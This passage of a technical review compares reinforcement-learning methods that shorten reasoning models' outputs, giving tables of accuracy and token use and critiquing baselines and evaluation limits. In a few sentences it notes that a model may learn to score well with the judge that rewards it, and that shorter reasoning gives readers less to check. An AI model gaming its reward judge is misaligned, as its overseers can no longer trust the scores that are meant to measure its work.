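
### Results for the penalty on correct responses

Arora and Zanette trained two Qwen models that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's output. They used 3,200 mathematics problems, eight responses to each, and only 100 rounds of training. With *α* = 0.1, the 7-billion-parameter model's responses on MATH500 fell from about 4,000 tokens to 2,800, and accuracy fell by 1 point. With *α* = 0.2, its responses on AIME 2024 fell from about 14,000 tokens to 9,000, and accuracy fell by 2 points, which is less than one problem out of 30.

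Not all of this shortening was due to the penalty, since responses on both tests also got shorter with *α* = 0. Compared with that run, which is the fairer baseline, a penalty of 0.2 cut token use by 77% on the grade-school problems in GSM8K and by 22% on AIME. The model shortened its responses more on the easier problems, although the formula includes no measure of difficulty.

Stronger penalties reduced accuracy more. At *α* = 0.4, length fell quickly and accuracy fell further than in the other runs. In *ConciseRL*, Dumitru, Peteleaza and colleagues (2025) tried *α* = 0.9 on the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Its responses on GSM8K shrank to about 1% of their original length, and accuracy fell from 76.3% to 16.1%. This happened even though the reward still guaranteed that a correct response earned more than a wrong one.

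Arora and Zanette also tested two simpler methods. They fine-tuned a model on the shortest correct response to each problem, and separately used DPO to favour the shortest correct response over the longest. Both gave a worse balance of accuracy and length than cutting off the original model's responses at a token limit. This suggests that picking the shortest correct responses is not enough to make good training data.

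### Losses outside mathematics

Yi and colleagues trained on mathematics problems and then tested their 7-billion-parameter model on other subjects too. They sampled one response per problem.

| Test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Tokens before | Tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 36.7% | 53.3% | 11,382 | 5,288 |
| AMC (competition mathematics) | 66.3% | 75.9% | 7,414 | 2,580 |
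| Olympiad problems | 52.0% | 50.7% | 7,762 | 3,410 |
| Minerva (mathematics and science) | 40.8% | 44.1% | 5,034 | 1,341 |
| MathQA (word problems) | 83.3% | 85.4% | 3,442 | 980 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 66.3% | 68.6% | 1,528 | 567 |
| BBH (mixed reasoning) | 68.3% | 63.1% | 2,126 | 535 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 50.6% | 49.5% | 8,683 | 5,228 |
| MBPP (programming) | 65.9% | 63.2% | 2,928 | 1,055 |
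| HumanEval (programming) | 85.4% | 79.9% | 3,841 | 1,318 |

Accuracy rose by an average of 7.1 points on the first four tests, which resemble the training problems. For the rest, the researchers report an average change of −0.48 points, but this excludes MBPP and HumanEval, which appear only in an appendix. Including them makes the average −1.7 points. The smaller, 1.5-billion-parameter model lost more on HumanEval, falling from 72.0% to 62.8%.

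The gains in competition mathematics also call for some caution. The AIME result is a difference of about five problems, with one attempt at each. The researchers limited responses to 16,000 tokens during testing. The original model averaged more than 11,000 on AIME, so some of its responses presumably reached the limit and counted as wrong. A model that writes less can gain accuracy under such a limit without reasoning any better. Arora and Zanette tested with a limit of about 32,000 tokens and reported small losses in accuracy instead.

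The penalty on correct responses also had mixed effects outside the model's training data. Yi and colleagues tested the published 7-billion-parameter model that Arora and Zanette had trained with *α* = 0.4. It scored 4.5 points lower than the original model on MathQA and 6.2 points lower on BBH, but 3.0 points higher on MMLU.

### Rewarding a judge's conciseness score

Dumitru and colleagues object that token counts don't distinguish useful text from useless text. In ConciseRL, a judge model rates each response's conciseness from 1 to 10 and is told to ignore correctness. The reward is a tenth of that score if the answer is right and zero if it is wrong. In a variant called "Separated", the model gets separate rewards for conciseness and accuracy, so a concise wrong answer still gets some reward.

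A judge could distinguish A from B in the pens example more fairly than a step count does. But C would probably score highest, since nothing in it is redundant and the judge isn't asked whether the subtraction makes sense.

The researchers describe the method as free of extra hyperparameters because nobody has to choose the strength of a length penalty. But the judge's scale still determines how much accuracy a model can lose for a given gain in conciseness without lowering its reward. If a model has an accuracy of 0.80 and an average conciseness score of 5, its average reward is about 0.80 × 0.5 = 0.40. If a shorter style scored 8, the model could earn the same reward with an accuracy of 0.50.

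The choice of judge affects how much shorter responses become. Averaged over five tests, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's responses shrank to 12% of their original length with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, 34% with GPT-4.1 mini, and 95% with GPT-4.1 nano. Changing the judge therefore has much the same effect as changing *λ*, but the effect is harder to predict.

These are the results on MATH500 with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge, with average tokens in brackets.

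| Difficulty level | Before training | ConciseRL | ConciseRL (Separated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 88.4% (3,686) | 95.3% (266) | 95.3% (118) |
| 2 | 85.6% (5,100) | 87.8% (454) | 77.8% (160) |
| 3 | 77.1% (9,949) | 87.6% (2,073) | 81.0% (477) |
| 4 | 73.4% (10,891) | 75.8% (2,739) | 64.8% (1,471) |
| 5 (hardest) | 50.0% (16,157) | 57.5% (8,029) | 47.8% (4,431) |

On the hardest problems, the standard version of the method gained 7.5 points and used half as many tokens, while the Separated version lost 2.2 points and used 3.6 times fewer tokens. The paper's summary combines the better figure from each version, giving a gain of 7.5 points with up to 3.6 times fewer tokens.

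The starting scores are also surprisingly low. Dumitru and colleagues measured 71.4% on MATH500 for the model before training, but Arora and Zanette measured about 84.5% for the same model, with far fewer tokens. ConciseRL's best result on this test, 80.6%, is below Arora and Zanette's starting score. The gap may be due to differences in how the researchers sampled responses, but it means that much of the reported gain could come from fixing the starting model's unusually poor performance.

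A second starting model, STILL-3-1.5B, scored higher before training but lost accuracy when trained with ConciseRL. Its average over five tests fell from 50.9% to 46.7%, while its responses shrank to about a quarter of their original length. The largest loss was on MMLU-Pro, a harder test of general knowledge, where accuracy fell from 32.0% to 19.9%. The first model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro also fell with every judge, by 1.3 to 8.3 points.

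Dumitru and colleagues show that length can fall sharply without a similar gain in conciseness. A run with Arora and Zanette's penalty cut length roughly in half, but the average conciseness score given by the judge, GPT-4.1 mini, rose only from 4.75 to 5.5. The Separated version raised the score from 4.5 to above 7, which is partly expected because the model had trained on the same judge's scores.

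### Adjusting the penalty to difficulty

Several newer methods reduce the penalty on questions the model often gets wrong. Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Dense, Not Long*, argue that this is necessary partly because wrong answers distort the comparison between correct ones. The mean reward in a group includes a zero for every wrong answer. If *n* of *G* responses are correct and only those carry a penalty, a correct response's advantage before scaling is:

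advantage = (1 − *n*/*G*) − *λ* × (*L* − (*n*/*G*) × mean correct length)

Suppose two of eight responses are correct, with 4,000 and 6,000 tokens. A fair formula would compare them with their average of 5,000, but this one compares them with a quarter of that, 1,250, so it penalizes even the shorter one. Peng and colleagues call this a diluted baseline.

The derivation is right, but the problem may be smaller than it looks. The gap between the two correct responses is 2*λ* whether or not the baseline is diluted. The average credit for being correct does shrink, by 10% if *λ* is 0.02, but dividing by the standard deviation would cancel most of that because the spread of rewards shrinks by a similar proportion.

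Their method, DDCA, calculates separate advantages for accuracy and length. For length, it compares each correct response only with the other correct ones, using the same sigmoid as Arora and Zanette, and multiplies the result by *n*/*G*, the fraction of responses that are correct. If two of eight responses are correct, length gets a quarter of the weight it gets when all eight are. The table shows results for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, again with average tokens in brackets.

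| Test | Before training | No length penalty | Linear penalty | DDCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 81.2% (1,683) | 85.1% (1,921) | 76.1% (421) | 85.0% (1,211) |
| MATH500 | 85.0% (4,662) | 86.1% (4,166) | 84.3% (3,069) | 86.2% (3,248) |
| AMC 2023 | 71.8% (7,945) | 76.1% (6,953) | 74.5% (5,336) | 76.3% (5,556) |
| AIME 2025 | 21.9% (12,158) | 25.0% (11,202) | 23.3% (10,160) | 26.5% (9,616) |

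DDCA used 19% fewer tokens on average than training without a length penalty, at about the same accuracy. On DeepScaleR, a model already trained with reinforcement learning, DDCA cut average length by 32% from the starting point, and accuracy fell from 72.5% to 72.2%.

The linear penalty lowered scores most on GSM8K, the easiest test. The same happened with DeepScaleR, whose GSM8K score fell from 86.9% to 77.2%. Large losses on easy questions fit the earlier calculation better than they fit a diluted baseline. In that calculation, length alone determines the advantage when every response is correct, whereas a diluted baseline should do the most harm on hard questions, where wrong answers are common.

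Peng and colleagues also removed each part of DDCA in turn. Without the difficulty weighting, accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 26.5% to 21.9%. When they put wrong answers back into the length comparison, accuracy fell only to 25.4%. Responses also got longer, though one would expect them to get shorter if dilution made the penalty too harsh. The difficulty weighting therefore has better support than the correction for dilution, although 4.6 points on this test is fewer than two problems.

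He and colleagues take a different approach, because they found that length matters mainly on questions a model solves some of the time. Their method, CARE, sorts 16 responses to a question by length and compares the accuracy of the shorter half with that of the longer half:

reward = *y* + *d* × *L*/(maximum length)

If the shorter half is more accurate, *d* is −1 and length lowers the reward. If the longer half is more accurate, *d* is +1 and length raises it. If they tie, *d* is zero and length has no effect. CARE therefore applies no length pressure to questions the model always answers correctly, which is where DDCA applies the most. These are the results for Qwen3-4B.

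| Test | Before training | Outcome reward only | CARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 90.2% (4,834) | 91.5% (2,962) | 92.4% (2,618) |
| AIME 2025 | 46.5% (12,968) | 48.9% (9,335) | 52.9% (8,455) |
| AIME 2026 | 50.8% (12,693) | 52.6% (8,657) | 55.6% (7,817) |
| HMMT 2026 | 23.3% (13,816) | 26.0% (10,113) | 28.6% (8,736) |

CARE cut average length by 38% from the starting model, but training on the outcome reward alone cut it by 30%. Training limited every response to 6,144 tokens, so the outcome-only run also had a hard token limit. For Qwen3-8B, CARE's advantage over the outcome-only run was smaller, at 1.0 point and 8% fewer tokens. The test limit of 16,384 tokens probably also made the starting models look worse than they were.

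The direction *d* is a noisy signal. If an odd number of the 16 responses are correct, the halves can't tie, so the length term applies at full strength even if length is irrelevant. With eight correct responses and no real effect of length, *d* would be nonzero 62% of the time. These errors should push in both directions equally often and largely cancel out over training. Weighting the term by the size of the accuracy gap, rather than applying it at full strength, lowered average accuracy for all three models that He and colleagues tested.

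### When quality is harder to check

It is easy to restrict a length penalty to correct responses when each problem has one right answer, as in mathematics, but many commercial tasks have no single right answer. *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a system that predicts what a shopper will search for next, based on what they have viewed and bought. Several predictions can be equally good, and a popular search term may look plausible even if the model ignored the shopper's history.

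The developers explain that a simple length penalty treats short chains alike, whether the shopper's intention was obvious or the model guessed, and long chains alike, whether they are repetitive or connect purchases from different categories. In their run with a fixed penalty, the model for a time predicted searches with almost no reasoning. This didn't last, because further training removed the remaining reasoning faster than the model could learn to base its predictions on the shopper's history without that reasoning.

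Their solution puts quality first. Each response gets a quality score *Q*, partly from a judge model that doesn't know how long the reasoning was. Only responses above a quality threshold take part in the length comparison, and only if there are at least two of them with different lengths. A low quantile of their lengths becomes the budget for that shopper, and the reward for a response that passes is roughly:

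reward = *Q* × exp(−*λ* × excess length / budget)

Suppose *Q* is 0.8, the budget is 20 tokens and *λ* is 0.2. A 30-token chain gets a reward of about 0.72. Chains of 20 and 5 tokens both get 0.8, so cutting a chain below the budget doesn't raise its reward. Another rule drops the length term if including it would rank a clearly worse response above a better one.

Compared with training on quality alone, the full method raised the quality measure from 73.2% to 78.6% and lowered the rate of unusable outputs from 3.6% to 1.6%. The median reasoning chain shrank from 62 tokens to 14. The judge that supplied part of the reward seems to have scored these results too, so some of the gain may come from learning to score well with that judge. A separate comparison, made before reinforcement learning, supports keeping some reasoning. Outputs produced with a short rationale focused on evidence matched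 shoppers' actual searches much better than those produced with no rationale, and slightly better than those produced with a full five-stage one.

### What a reader loses

None of these rewards measures whether someone can check the result, and there is little direct evidence on what readers lose when reasoning gets shorter. Yi and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash label each part of their model's reasoning on mathematics problems before and after training. The share of text spent on checking and correcting earlier steps fell by 14.1 percentage points, while the share of filler fell by only 4.8. Because the responses also became much shorter, the amount of checking must have fallen proportionally more than its share did. But the labels may be unreliable, since several headings in the published prompt don't match the definitions below them. For example, the definition under "Verification & Explanation"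 describes redundant remarks. Dumitru and colleagues describe their shorter chains as easier to interpret, but a judge's conciseness score doesn't measure ease of interpretation. The earlier finding that DeepSeek-R1's chains had little redundancy and gave weaker models little help suggests that conciseness and ease of interpretation can conflict. The shopping system is an extreme case. The version that runs on phones writes no visible reasoning, so a reader can check only the predicted search.
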